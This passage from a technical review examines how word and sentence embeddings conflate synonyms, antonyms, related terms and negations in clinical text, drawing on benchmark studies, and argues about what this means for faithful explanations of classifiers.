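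When Brown and colleagues tested the same embeddings on two datasets, correlations approached 0.75 on the similarity set from WordSim-353, but only 0.5 on the SimLex-999 nouns. Both tests are meant to measure similarity and use much the same kind of word, so the gap is probably due largely to the related but dissimilar pairs in SimLex-999. None of the twelve models Kacmajor and Kelleher tested scored above 0.42 on SimLex-999. Their WordNet-based models beat the embeddings at similarity but did much worse at thematic relations, so a model can capture similarity without capturing thematic relations well.

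Disagreement between raters can't explain the low scores, at least for verbs. SimVerb-3500, a larger set of verb pairs rated under similar instructions, shares 170 pairs with SimLex-999. Brown and colleagues report that the average ratings from the two studies correlate at 0.91 on these pairs. One of their best embeddings scored only 0.30 on the SimLex-999 verbs and 0.35 on SimVerb-3500.

### Testing one relation at a time

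"Related" covers many different relations, so a good score on general relatedness gives little evidence of which ones an embedding captures. Brown and colleagues therefore used 19 sets of ratings, most of which each covered one specific relation. For places, for instance, raters judged how common it is for someone to sleep in a bedroom, a bathtub or a car. For objects, different sets covered similarity in use, shape, colour and the movements people make when handling them.

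Brown and colleagues compared eight kinds of embedding, trained on about 1.9 billion words from Wikipedia and film subtitles. One was a table of PMI values with the negative ones set to zero. Another was GloVe, which fits short vectors to the co-occurrence counts of a whole collection of text. The other six came from skip-gram and CBOW, using the word vectors, the context vectors or the average of the two for each. Varying the settings gave 96 models, and the researchers set aside 12 that failed on every relation.

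Skip-gram was best at similarity. For relatedness, including relations such as *arrest* and *criminal* or *knife* and *chef*, the ten best models were all versions of GloVe. But the methods differ only in degree. GloVe did about as well on verbs and their typical participants as it did on similar nouns. This is useful to a psychologist who wants one tool for many relations, but it means that a high cosine in an explanation could come from either kind of relation.

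Brown and colleagues expected long windows to help with events and their participants, and within GloVe they generally did. But GloVe with any window size beat the other methods with long windows. Hershcovich and colleagues' finding that long windows favour relatedness still looks right for a given method, though the choice of method can matter more than window size.

Part of GloVe's advantage may come from combining word and context vectors, which captures whether words occur together as well as whether they share contexts. This fits the results of Torabi Asr and colleagues. It can't be the whole reason, because averaging the two kinds of vector in skip-gram and CBOW improved their results on thematic relations, but not to GloVe's level. Brown and colleagues say they have no obvious explanation for the difference.

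The embeddings did well on pairs of events and people, such as *wedding* and *bride*, but badly on pairs of events and things, such as *birthday* and *food*. Raters gave *birthday* and *food* a high score because there is nearly always food at a birthday party. But most food has nothing to do with birthdays, so the two words appear in different contexts and their cosine is low. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show that a birthday suggests food more strongly than food suggests a birthday. The same problem could arise in medicine. A rare disease and a common symptom that nearly always comes with it could have a low cosine, because most notes that mention the symptom are about something else.

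Cosine similarity doesn't capture roles either. *Cop* and *criminal* are both related to *arrest*, but the embeddings cannot represent which one arrests and which one gets arrested, so Brown and colleagues had to merge the ratings for the two roles. The same problem would arise with a drug that relieves nausea and a drug that causes it.

### Antonyms and words with several senses

Brown and colleagues removed the antonyms from their verb sets before testing, so their verb scores exclude the hardest pairs. Scoring an embedding with and without antonyms shows how much these pairs affect the result. The correlations below are for ConceptNet embeddings, which combine text statistics with a hand-built network of facts about words.

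| Set of verb pairs | All pairs | Without antonyms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.572 | 0.675 |
| SimLex-999 verbs | 0.533 | 0.706 |
| MultiSimVerb | 0.665 | 0.750 |

Antonyms and near-antonyms make up only about a tenth of each set, yet removing them raises the correlation by 0.09 to 0.17. Raters gave these pairs consistently low scores, but their cosines are moderate to high. Negative cosines are small, down to about −0.1 for ConceptNet, and mostly belong to unrelated words rather than to antonyms (radiology embeddings are a reported exception).

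Low correlations on antonyms may reflect a problem with the test rather than show that embeddings misrepresent meaning. When raters see *calm* next to *agitated*, they notice the contrast most and judge the pair by it. When people rate the words feature by feature instead, they find antonyms almost as similar as synonyms. Cosine similarity is closer to this second kind of rating because it combines everything the embedding encodes about the two words.

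Neither this nor Sahlgren's defence of a broad notion of similarity helps a clinician, who has the contrast between *calm* and *agitated* in mind, as the raters did.

Words with several senses cause a different problem. *Discharge* can mean that a patient goes home or that a wound is leaking, but word2vec gives both senses the same vector. A rater who sees *discharge* next to *pus* immediately picks the second sense. Verbs such as *make* and *get* cause the same problem, and they often carry little meaning of their own, as in "make a comment". When Brown and colleagues dropped pairs with six such verbs, the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.39 on the SimLex-999 verbs, but only from 0.35 to 0.37 on SimVerb-3500. Building the vectors of ERNIE, a contextual model, from dictionary example sentences helps more. It raises the correlation on SimVerb-3500 without antonyms by 12 or 13 percentage points,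 and the verbs with the most senses gain the most.

### People and cosines on the same pairs

A similarity rating alone can't show whether people see two words as opposites or as unrelated. Schulte im Walde (2020) avoided this problem in *Distinguishing between paradigmatic semantic relations across word classes* by having people rate every word pair for several relations.

The study used 99 German nouns, 99 verbs and 99 adjectives, balanced for how common they are and how many senses they have. For each word, ten people proposed a synonym, an antonym and a hypernym (a word for a broader category, as *infection* is for *pneumonia*). Participants then rated a selection of the pairs from 0 to 5 for each relation. *Befehlen* and *gehorchen* (command and obey) scored 4.4 for antonymy, 0.3 for synonymy and 0.1 for hypernymy.

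People clearly separated antonyms from synonyms and hypernyms, but had more trouble telling synonyms from hypernyms, especially among verbs and adjectives. Schulte im Walde computed cosines from word counts in a web collection of about 12 billion words. Within each word class, the cosines were very similar for all three relations, so they did not clearly separate even antonyms from the other two. Narrowing the window from 20 words to 5 on each side made no real difference.

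The text may still contain differences between the relations that the cosine misses. To test this, Schulte im Walde trained simple classifiers to tell the relations apart two at a time. One version used the difference between the count vectors of the two words in a pair. Another used the sequences of words that occur between them, which would capture phrases like "from X to Y".

When choosing between synonym and antonym for adjectives, the classifier with difference vectors labelled 41 of the 58 synonym pairs as antonyms. The classifier with word sequences made this mistake for only 11, but it often gave no answer because the 12 billion words of text contained no usable phrase connecting the pair. If a missing answer counts as an error, most of the classifiers in the study did worse than always guessing the more common relation.

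### Similarity and relatedness of medical terms

In medicine, the best-known pair of tests is UMNSRS, which Pakhomov and colleagues published in 2010. It has 566 pairs of terms rated for similarity and 587 rated for relatedness, both on a scale from 0 to 1,600. The terms come from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies, and nearly all are single words.

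Schulz and Juric (2020), in *Can Embeddings Adequately Represent Medical Terminology?*, tested many publicly available embeddings on both sets. They kept only the pairs for which every embedding had a vector for both words, which left 352 pairs for similarity and 347 for relatedness. The table gives the correlations for four of the embeddings. FastText is similar to word2vec but builds a word's vector partly from pieces of its spelling.

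| Embedding | Training text | Similarity | Relatedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fastText | Biomedical abstracts, a medical thesaurus and hospital notes | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| fastText | Web pages | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GloVe | Non-medical text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| fastText | Wikipedia | 0.53 | 0.49 |

All four did better on similarity than on relatedness. This doesn't prove that they measure similarity, because the two sets don't contain exactly the same pairs, and because similarity and relatedness tend to rise together, so an embedding can do well on one by tracking the other. A better test would use only pairs rated high for relatedness and low for similarity, and check whether their cosines are lower than those of synonyms.

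Small tests also make it hard to compare embeddings. On two older medical sets, with 29 and 36 pairs, Schulz and Juric found that differences in correlation as large as 0.2 were often not statistically significant. On Bio-SimLex, which has 988 pairs, fastText trained on general web pages scored 0.77, higher than every biomedical word embedding, so the test may not require much medical knowledge.

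Researchers can also use a test in a way that removes the distinction it was built to measure. Dynomant, Lelong and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding for the French Natural Language in Health Care*, trained embeddings on 641,279 documents from the university hospital in Rouen. They translated what they could of UMNSRS into French, which gave 308 pairs from the similarity set and 317 from the relatedness set. An embedding passed on a pair if the second term was among the ten nearest neighbours of the first, and their example of a pair that should pass is *flu* and *virus*. This is a reasonable check that an embedding has learned something about medicine, but a related pair like *flu* and *virus* counts as much as a pair of synonyms.

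### Hundreds of thousands of medical synonyms

Schulz and Juric thought that a few hundred common terms could not represent medical language, so they built much larger sets of term pairs from SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary with 349,548 concepts. They took similar pairs from the synonyms it lists for many concepts. For dissimilar pairs, they matched each term with either a random term or the term closest in spelling that SNOMED CT didn't list as similar. Their largest set has 726,158 pairs. Across all the sets, 92% of the terms have more than one word.

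They also divided the synonyms into easy pairs, which are spelled alike, such as *sacrum sprain* and *sacral sprain*, and hard pairs, which are spelled differently, such as *malaria* and *paludism*. In the hard sets with closely spelled dissimilar pairs, spelling is misleading because the synonyms look different and the terms with different meanings look alike. *Hyperthyroidism* and *hypothyroidism* would be a typical example of a closely spelled dissimilar pair.

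Three doctors judged whether the two terms in each of 1,200 sampled pairs could replace each other in consultation notes, which is almost exactly the substitution test for synonymy. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They had no particular trouble with the closely spelled pairs. They sometimes disagreed with the vocabulary, for example by judging that *abortion in first trimester* and *induced termination of pregnancy* were not the same.

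The embeddings did far worse than the doctors. In the set that pairs each concept's official name with its synonyms, the best accuracy was 79.2% on easy pairs and 58.5% on hard ones, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are slightly inflated because Schulz and Juric chose the cut-off between "similar" and "dissimilar" that gave each embedding its highest accuracy. When the dissimilar pairs were random, all the medical word embeddings did well and scored about the same.

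This is strong evidence that embeddings can't be trusted to recognise medical synonyms, but only weak evidence about relatedness. Most of the terms are phrases, so the programs have to combine the vectors of their words, and two phrases that share most of their words will look similar whatever the remaining word means. Some of the errors therefore come from how the programs combine vectors, and would remain even if every word had a perfect vector.

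### What the neighbours of a symptom are

An explanation that lists the words nearest to a note depends on which words rank highest. Correlations don't directly show which words those are, because test designers choose the pairs. Two studies examined the nearest neighbours.

Chen, He and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating semantic relations in neural word embeddings with biomedical and general domain*, trained embeddings on 322,339 health-related Wikipedia articles. For 22,271 terms, they looked up synonyms, antonyms and other relatives in WordNet and the UMLS. For each relation, they computed the share of terms that had at least one such relative among their nearest neighbours.

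The shares for synonyms and antonyms were almost identical. This comparison favours synonyms, because terms with synonyms in WordNet have about four on average, while terms with antonyms have only 1.4. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for these numbers, antonyms scored higher. The adjustment may overcorrect, since their formula appears to give no extra credit for finding a second or third synonym. Neither result gives a reader good reason to assume that a near neighbour is a synonym rather than an antonym.

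Medical relations, such as that between a drug and the disease it may treat, scored poorly on the adjusted measure. A context window wider than the study's five words on each side might improve the scores.

*Lexicon Development for COVID-19-related Concepts Using Open-source Word Embedding Sources* (Parikh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2021) came closest to the situation of a clinician reading an explanation. The researchers took about two dozen terms for symptoms, findings and disorders, such as *fever*, *dry cough* and *hypoxia*, and retrieved the 20 nearest neighbours of each from seven public embeddings. An informatician, a general internist and a medical student labelled every neighbour as a synonym, a negation, a different symptom, a disease, a body part and so on. The three labellers agreed closely overall, but for *malaise* Cohen's kappa between some of them was only about 0.4. Like alpha,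 kappa is 1 for perfect agreement.

In the embeddings that treat each word as a unit, an average of only 2.0 to 3.4 of the 20 neighbours were synonyms. When the query was a symptom, about 6.6 were other symptoms, so these were at least about twice as common as synonyms. *Fever*, for example, brought up its synonym *pyrexia*, but also *chills* and *diarrhea*, because symptoms co-occur and share a category.

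Embeddings that use spelling found more synonyms, 7.2 on average. Many were variants like *fevers* or *feverish*, which add little for a reader who already knows *fever*. The other embeddings found fewer synonyms but more medical equivalents of everyday words, such as *cephalea* for *headache*. The synonym counts may be too high. Parikh and colleagues give *rhinorrhea* as a medical term for *nasal congestion*, but rhinorrhea is a runny nose, not a blocked one.

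Some neighbours meant that the symptom was absent. *Hypoxia*, a shortage of oxygen, averaged 2.3 negations among its 20 neighbours, including *normoxia*, a normal level of oxygen. *Congestion* averaged 1.6, and most other terms averaged fewer than one. These counts include single expressions such as *afebrile* and *fever-free* but not denials with a separate word, as in "no fever", so the low numbers are only partly reassuring.

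Queries with a qualifier returned words related to each half of the phrase instead of other names for the symptom. *Dry cough* returned words like *wet* and *runny*, and *chest pain* returned an average of 8.4 body parts.

Parikh and colleagues nevertheless found the embeddings useful, because they were building a list of search terms and people checked every candidate. They then searched discharge summaries with the synonyms that passed. An annotator can reject a wrong neighbour in a few seconds, but in an explanation of a risk score it would reach the clinician unchecked.

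### Which similarity a task needs

A more general objection to tests of this kind is that no single notion of similarity is right for every task. Lake and Murphy (2021) wanted to know whether embeddings capture category membership, and counted sensitivity to other relations as a failure. Brown and colleagues call the same sensitivity "a feature, rather than a bug", because they wanted to model how people understand sentences, where it helps to know that waitresses serve customers.

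The medical results support the objection. Besides synonyms, Schulz and Juric tested whether embeddings place diagnostic procedures closer to therapeutic procedures than to organisms. ELMoPubMed, a contextual model trained on biomedical abstracts, did best on this test, with an error rate of 5.6%, but it had scored 50.4% on the hard synonyms, no better than guessing. The fastText embedding that did best on the hard synonyms had an error rate of 13.9% on the categories, so neither embedding was better on both tests.

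A correlation is hard to interpret without knowing what the raters judged and which pairs they saw. An embedding could score 0.75 on the similarity set from WordSim-353 even if it treated every antonym as a synonym. An embedding with a lower score on SimLex-999 can still be adequate for predicting which patients will return to hospital, since that task may benefit from representing agitation and insomnia as related.

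The test Parikh and colleagues carried out is more useful for explanations made of neighbouring words. A developer can take the terms that matter on the ward, list their neighbours in the embedding the classifier uses, and have clinicians label each neighbour. If only three of the 20 words nearest to *agitated* could replace it in a note, clinicians should know that before they read "close to *agitated*" as a description of the patient.

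## Do contextual and present-day embedding models remove the problem?

Current models remove part of the problem. They give *cold* different vectors when it means the illness and when it means the temperature, and the best can often distinguish a statement from its reversal when both reuse the same amount of wording. But a sentence and its negation still usually have a high cosine similarity, so a reader can't tell from closeness alone whether a note reports a finding or rules it out.

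### Separating the senses of a word

Unlike word2vec, a contextual model can give *cold* one vector when a patient has a cold and another when the patient feels cold. ELMo, released in 2018, computes these vectors with a network that runs through the sentence in both directions. BERT, from the same year, uses attention, which recomputes each word's vector as a weighted sum over all the words in the text:

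$$h_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,Vx_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_m)/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the current vector of word $j$, $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices the model learns in training, and $d$ is the number of entries in $Qx_i$. The weight $a_{ij}$ sets how much word $j$ contributes to the new vector of word $i$. BERT computes several such sums in parallel, applies nonlinear steps to them, and repeats the procedure 12 or 24 times. The word *no* can therefore change the vector of *agitation* in "no agitation", which is impossible with fixed word vectors.

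In *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) computed vectors for the word *cold* in 30 sentences from web pages and clinical notes, using ELMo and the larger version of BERT. For each model they tried a general version and one trained on intensive-care notes from the MIMIC-III database. They then reduced the vectors to two dimensions to plot them. With both versions of BERT, the vectors formed two clear groups, one for temperature and one for illness, but with the general ELMo the two senses were mixed. The plot is better evidence for BERT than against ELMo, because senses that overlap in two dimensions may still be separate in the original vectors, which have hundreds more.

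In a second plot, Si and colleagues compared *tylenol*, *motrin*, *pain* and *herpes*, using 50 sentences from the notes for each word. The two drugs overlapped almost completely, *pain* was nearby and *herpes* was far away. So a contextual model still places words close together when they are related by category or theme. Tylenol and Motrin are both painkillers, but a doctor would not swap them for a patient with kidney disease.

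Contextual vectors are clearly better for many practical purposes. On one standard set of clinical notes, where the task is to find every problem, test and treatment, the best fixed embedding reached an F1 score of 85.07 and BERT reached 90.25. (F1 combines the share of correct answers among those given with the share of all correct answers found. Its maximum is 100 here.)

### Why *calm* still fits where *agitated* was

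BERT learns mainly by filling in blanks. The training program hides some of the words in a text, 15% in the original recipe, and adjusts the model to predict them:

$$p(w \mid \text{rest of the text}) = \frac{e^{h\cdot u_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{h\cdot u_{w'}}}$$

The model computes a vector $h$ at the blank and has an output vector $u_w$ for each word $w$. If *calm* and *agitated* occur equally often in "patient appeared ___ during the night", the best prediction gives them equal probabilities, which requires $h\cdot u_{calm} = h\cdot u_{agitated}$. Every sentence of this kind adds a similar constraint, so the two output vectors become similar, much as word vectors do in skip-gram.

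Other sentences fit only one of the two words. For example, only *agitated* fits "Appeared ___ and needed a sedative", and BERT can combine clues like this from anywhere in the text. Its training therefore rewards representing the difference more than word2vec's does, but it doesn't give this difference more weight than everything the two words share. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reviews earlier tests in which contextual models tended to make the same prediction whether or not the sentence contained a negation.

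Miletic and Sariyar (2022), in *Explaining Contextualized Word Embeddings in Biomedical Research*, try to explain this kind of training to clinicians using the ideas of the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. For Saussure, a word like *tree* has its meaning only through its differences from *bush*, *branch*, *trunk* and other words. Miletic and Sariyar compare the training of BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on biomedical text, to two operations in Saussure's account, choosing one word from the possible alternatives and combining words into a sequence. The model learns to choose words by filling in blanks, and to combine them by judging whether one sentence really followed another.

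The comparison explains well why context matters. In one of Miletic and Sariyar's examples, a sentence about a patient's cat having viral pneumonia should not add pneumonia to the patient's record. But the comparison doesn't help distinguish synonyms from antonyms, because *restless* and *calm* are both alternatives to *agitated*. Miletic and Sariyar think the theory can give lay users some trust in the model, but that experts often need more. They compare explaining what the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ correspond to with explaining why English speakers call a tree "tree".

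### How the choice of pairs decides what closeness means

Filling in blanks produces a vector for each word, but gives no particular meaning to the cosine between two whole sentences. Developers of sentence-embedding models therefore add a stage called contrastive training. They combine the word vectors into a single vector, often by averaging, and then train on pairs of texts that belong together. If a text has vector $x$, its partner has vector $x^+$ and some other texts have vectors $y_1, \dots, y_n$, a common version of the training minimises

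$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(x,x^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\cos(x,y_j)/\tau}}$$

This pulls the partners together and pushes the other texts away. The constant $\tau$ is small, which makes the closest wrong texts count most.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose $x$ is "no evidence of pneumonia" and its partner is a paraphrase with a cosine of 0.90. With 100 unrelated texts at 0.10 and $\tau = 0.05$, the loss is about 0.00001, so the model has almost nothing left to learn. If "evidence of pneumonia" is added to the texts to push away, with a cosine of 0.95, the loss rises to 1.3. Training strongly pushes the model to separate "evidence of pneumonia" from $x$ only if it is among those texts, and a random selection will rarely include it.

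Some training pairs may even draw opposites together. A search model learns from questions paired with their answers, and "Does the patient have pneumonia?" can be paired with a yes or a no, so training pulls both answers toward the same question. If a developer paired notes from the same patient instead, the model would learn to place agitation near insomnia. Some biomedical models are trained on pairs of synonyms from medical ontologies. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) says that the similarity a model learns "depends entirely on what it was trained to do".

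The usual tests don't correct for this. Cao points out that the main benchmark collection for these models leans toward search, classification and clustering, where topic matters most. Even the rating scale for sentence similarity is largely about topic. It runs from sentences on different topics to fully equivalent ones, with no separate rating for sentences that contradict each other.

### Tests on negated sentences

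Medical researchers already use cosines to judge whether two texts agree. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) had language models extract facts from pathology and radiology reports, and scored free-text answers, such as the type of disease, by their cosine similarity to the annotators' answers. A high cosine, such as 0.96, is hard to interpret without the cosines of other pairs from the same model, because the range of cosines differs between models. The E5 models that Cao tested gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 even to sentences on different topics.

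Cao tested whether ten models place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. The test used a public set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, and a program wrote a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. When people had rated the two original sentences as close paraphrases, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases, averaged over the eight newer models. When the ratings were a step lower, between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, the second sentence was closer in only about half of cases, so these models place a negated sentence about as close to the original as a sentence that says roughly the same thing.

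A second test, SemAntoNeg, combines negation with antonyms. The model has to choose the correct paraphrase of a sentence from three candidates, for example by matching "the patient is not dead" with "the patient is alive". The table shows the accuracies for some of the models. SFR-Embedding-2_R and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct build on large language models with about seven billion parameters. The last column gives the result of a repair explained in the section on fixes below.

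| Model | Negation only (guessing: 50%) | Negation and antonyms (guessing: 33%) | The same after re-weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 71% | 32% | 45% |
| e5-base-v2 | 73% | 55% | 71% |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 84% | 66% | 81% |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | not tested | 59% | 72% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | not tested | 82% | 87% |

Embedding models built on large language models don't always do better. The Qwen model did best, but SFR-Embedding-2_R did worse than two much smaller models in the table.

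Tests like these can confuse shared wording with shared meaning, a problem Frias (2026) examines in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Negating a sentence usually adds or changes a word or two, while paraphrasing it replaces most of its words. A model that measured only shared wording would therefore place the negation closer to the original, and the test could not show whether the model represents negation at all. Frias wrote short software and clinical instructions, matched reversals and faithful rewordings so that both shared the same number of words with the original, and tested nine set-ups of seven models.

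Without the matching, the reversal moved the vector less than the rewording did in all 180 comparisons, but with it, the reversal moved the vector more in 29 of 36. The two best models, from the bge and mxbai families, separated reversals from paraphrases with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 to 0.90, while others were near chance. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) also found that only some models separate a negation from a harmless change to a sentence. Frias used only ten pairs in each category and one person's labels, so the ranking of the models could easily change.

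Saying that embeddings can't represent negation therefore seems too strong. But clinical notes aren't matched for shared words. In ordinary text, reversals share more words with the original than paraphrases do, so the unmatched results show what someone would see in a list of nearest sentences. Frias also tested a check in a working AI system that was meant to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It caught none of 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a cosine of 0.96. Changes from *must* to *should* and changes of quantity were even harder to detect than negations, which is worrying for anyone comparing texts that contain doses.

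### A correct answer and a visible difference in the vector

Language models can detect negation correctly even when their sentence vectors barely reflect it. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 6,000 radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. Models had to find statements that ruled out an abnormality or didn't suggest one, and the researchers scored the models on alert words such as *fracture* and *tumor*. GPT-5.3 Chat, with ten examples in its prompt, reached an F1 of 0.974 out of 1. BERT and two related models reached 0.982 to 0.985 after fine-tuning on 4,200 hand-labelled reports. Follow-up reports on the same patient could be in both the training and the test data, which may have slightly raised the fine-tuned models' scores.

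BERT succeeded here although it is an old and small model. It labelled each word using that word's own contextual vector, without first compressing the whole report into one vector.

Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, compared encoding two sentences separately with processing them together. The sentences in each test pair share nearly all their words. Some pairs have the same meaning, and others don't, such as "the patient pushed the nurse" and "the nurse pushed the patient". When a language model computed a vector for each sentence separately, the cosine between the vectors barely distinguished the two kinds of pair. Dedicated embedding models did little better, with areas under the curve mostly between 0.55 and 0.65. E5-Mistral-7B, which builds on a large language model, scored 0.61. But when models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters processed both sentences together, a simple classifier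 on their internal state scored 0.90 to 0.96.

Deng concludes that the model computes sameness of meaning from the pair and that the separate vectors don't hold it. Part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because one comparison fits a linear classifier to the two concatenated vectors. Such a classifier scores each sentence separately and adds the scores, so it can't check whether the two match. More flexible classifiers recovered some of the difference from the separate vectors, with scores of 0.68 to 0.87, though they needed about forty times as many training pairs. The pairs also test word order, not negation, but the practical lesson probably carries over, because people usually compare vectors by cosine, which performed badly.

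Reading both texts together isn't always enough either. Deng found that some search models that do this still scored only 0.55 to 0.64, probably because they were trained to judge relevance. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), the language model LLaMA 3.1 gave overly high similarity scores to radiology reports that differed by a single negation.

Language models also make mistakes with negation when they answer questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that when a question was changed to its negation, models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 changed their answer in only 29% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that accuracy on negated prompts was as low as 45% for one Mistral model, although the negation consistently shifted the model's internal scores in the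 right direction. Producing a new answer to a negated question seems harder than spotting "no evidence of" in a report.

A vector can also encode a negation that barely changes the cosine. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how adding *not* to a phrase changes its text vector in models that match text with images. The change was about 31% of the vector's length, and its direction was similar across concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. If the vectors with and without *not* both have length 1, a change of that size gives a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95, between them. Someone who looked only at the cosine would think almost nothing had changed, but a classifier could give that direction a large weight.

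### Fixes and what they cost

Cao's repair leaves the model unchanged but adjusts how much each entry of the vector counts. Cao computed how much each entry helps place a paraphrase closer than a negation, averaged this over the training examples, and gave the helpful entries exponentially larger weights. Weights from 200 antonym-test examples raised the eight newer models' average accuracy on that test from 59% to 74%. But weights from the plain-negation test raised antonym-test accuracy by only about two points, so the entries that help with one form of reversal don't necessarily help with another.

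Other researchers retrain the model to push a sentence's vector away from those of sentences with the reversed meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does this with examples of negation and hedging that a language model wrote. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) applies the idea to a model that matches chest X-rays with text. The model's vectors for "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) and "no pleural effusion" were hardly separate before the extra training and more clearly separate afterwards. The improvement was greatest for sentences in the fixed format of the training examples, and the model still had trouble with more natural phrasing.

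Retraining can also make a model worse at tasks it used to do well. When Deng fine-tuned three embedding models on pairs with shared wording, the models' scores on such pairs rose to between 0.87 and 0.93. But their correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity fell from almost 0.9 to about 0.6, and they got worse at recognising duplicate questions.

In Frias, a rule meant to repair the problem by taking shared wording into account had an accuracy, averaged over harmful and harmless changes, of 75% on the texts used to develop it but only 53% on texts from a separate writing session. A hospital that tests a repair only on its own template sentences could likewise overestimate how well it works.

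Some developers handle negation outside the vectors. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) searched for medical abstracts that contradict a given claim. An elaborate search with embeddings had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023, the score a system would get if the first correct abstract were always around 43rd in the list. Ordinary keyword search, followed by a filter for 23 clinical negation phrases and a model that checks for contradiction, reached 0.750.

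In *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026) tested a system that answers questions about patient records. It labels every fact with its assertion status, such as present, absent or family history, and chooses which facts to retrieve according to the type of question. Its accuracy was 8.8 percentage points higher than that of a system that searched the notes with embeddings. The labels alone didn't improve overall accuracy, so much of the gain came from matching the search to the question. The exact size of the gain deserves little weight, because Stinard built both the system and the test, and an audit found that 56% of the automatically written reference answers were defective.

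### Where older methods are still useful

For some tasks, people mostly want closeness in topic. In *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, Zelina, Řeháček and colleagues (2026) looked for similar cases among 4,267 Czech breast cancer patients, so that doctors could learn from earlier ones. They compared doc2vec with an older method, latent semantic analysis, and a newer one, RobeCzech. Latent semantic analysis compresses a table of word counts into a few dozen or a few hundred numbers per document. RobeCzech is a Czech relative of BERT, which they had fine-tuned to recognise the type of each section in a note.

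The researchers represented each patient as a set of vectors, one per note, and tried three ways of comparing the sets. Three clinicians rated 50 pairs of patients on ten aspects, such as treatment and family history. The measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Spearman's.

Latent semantic analysis did as well as any other method, with an average correlation of 0.31. Doc2vec reached 0.30 with one way of comparing patients, but only 0.01 to 0.15 with the other two. RobeCzech alone didn't make the ten best combinations. Zelina and colleagues didn't test any of the models in the table above, so these results don't show that counting words beats current embedding models. The results may also favour latent semantic analysis because an early version of the system, which used the same method, chose the patients for the clinicians to compare.

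Averaging obscures large differences between the aspects. For type of treatment, the best combinations reached correlations of about 0.6, because oncology notes contain a lot of information about treatment. For medication, allergies and side effects, the correlations were mostly much lower. The clinicians disagreed with each other about allergies and side effects, and each correlation came from ranking only five patients, so it isn't clear how much of the failure is due to the embeddings.

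## Does closeness in the embedding space prevent a faithful explanation of a classifier?

Closeness in the embedding space does not prevent a faithful explanation. Two words can have almost the same vector and still get opposite scores from a classifier, and several kinds of explanation report those scores correctly. Closeness does make any explanation that describes a vector by its nearest words unreliable. It also makes a correct explanation easy to misread, because the highlighted word *agitated* looks the same whether the classifier responded to agitation or only to the topic of agitation.

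### The argument that it does

The argument has five steps.

1. A classifier built on embeddings receives a list of numbers, and nobody can name what any of them measures.
2. The classifier's weights apply to these numbers, so the weights explain nothing to a clinician.
3. To make the numbers readable, we have to name them, or the whole vector, by the words that lie closest.
4. The closest words are a mixture of synonyms, antonyms and co-occurring symptoms, so the names are unreliable.
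5. Therefore nobody can explain faithfully what the output depended on.

The numbers do lack names, and the neighbours are mixed. But the third step is wrong, because looking up neighbours is only one way to get from the numbers back to words.

### From weights to words

Suppose a program represents a note by the average of its $n$ word vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and a linear classifier applies the weights $w$ to that average. Then

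$$w\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w\cdot v_i}{n}$$

The right-hand side has one term per word, and these terms plus the constant add up exactly to the classifier's score. So we can tell a clinician how much *agitated* contributed without naming any dimension. The clinician can't interpret the weights by themselves, but multiplying them by a word's vector gives the contribution of a word the clinician can read.

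Paragraph vectors, which come from further training, don't split up this neatly. One can still delete a word, compute a new vector and compare the two outputs, but random sampling can change the output a little even when the note stays the same. Averaging over repeated runs would deal with this, but it would require many training runs for every word in the note.

### Two classifiers and the same two words

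Suppose *agitated* has the vector (0.99, 0.14) and *calm* has the vector (0.99, −0.14). The first coordinate represents what the words have in common, and the second represents the contrast between them. Both vectors have a length of almost exactly 1, so their cosine is about 0.99² − 0.14², or 0.96.

I'll call a linear classifier with weights (0, 10) the contrast classifier, because it uses only the contrast. It gives *agitated* a score of 1.4 and *calm* a score of −1.4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. A second linear classifier, the topic classifier, has weights (10, 0) and gives both words a score of 9.9. The cosine between the two words is 0.96 whichever classifier the hospital uses, so the hospital can't tell from closeness alone which one it has.

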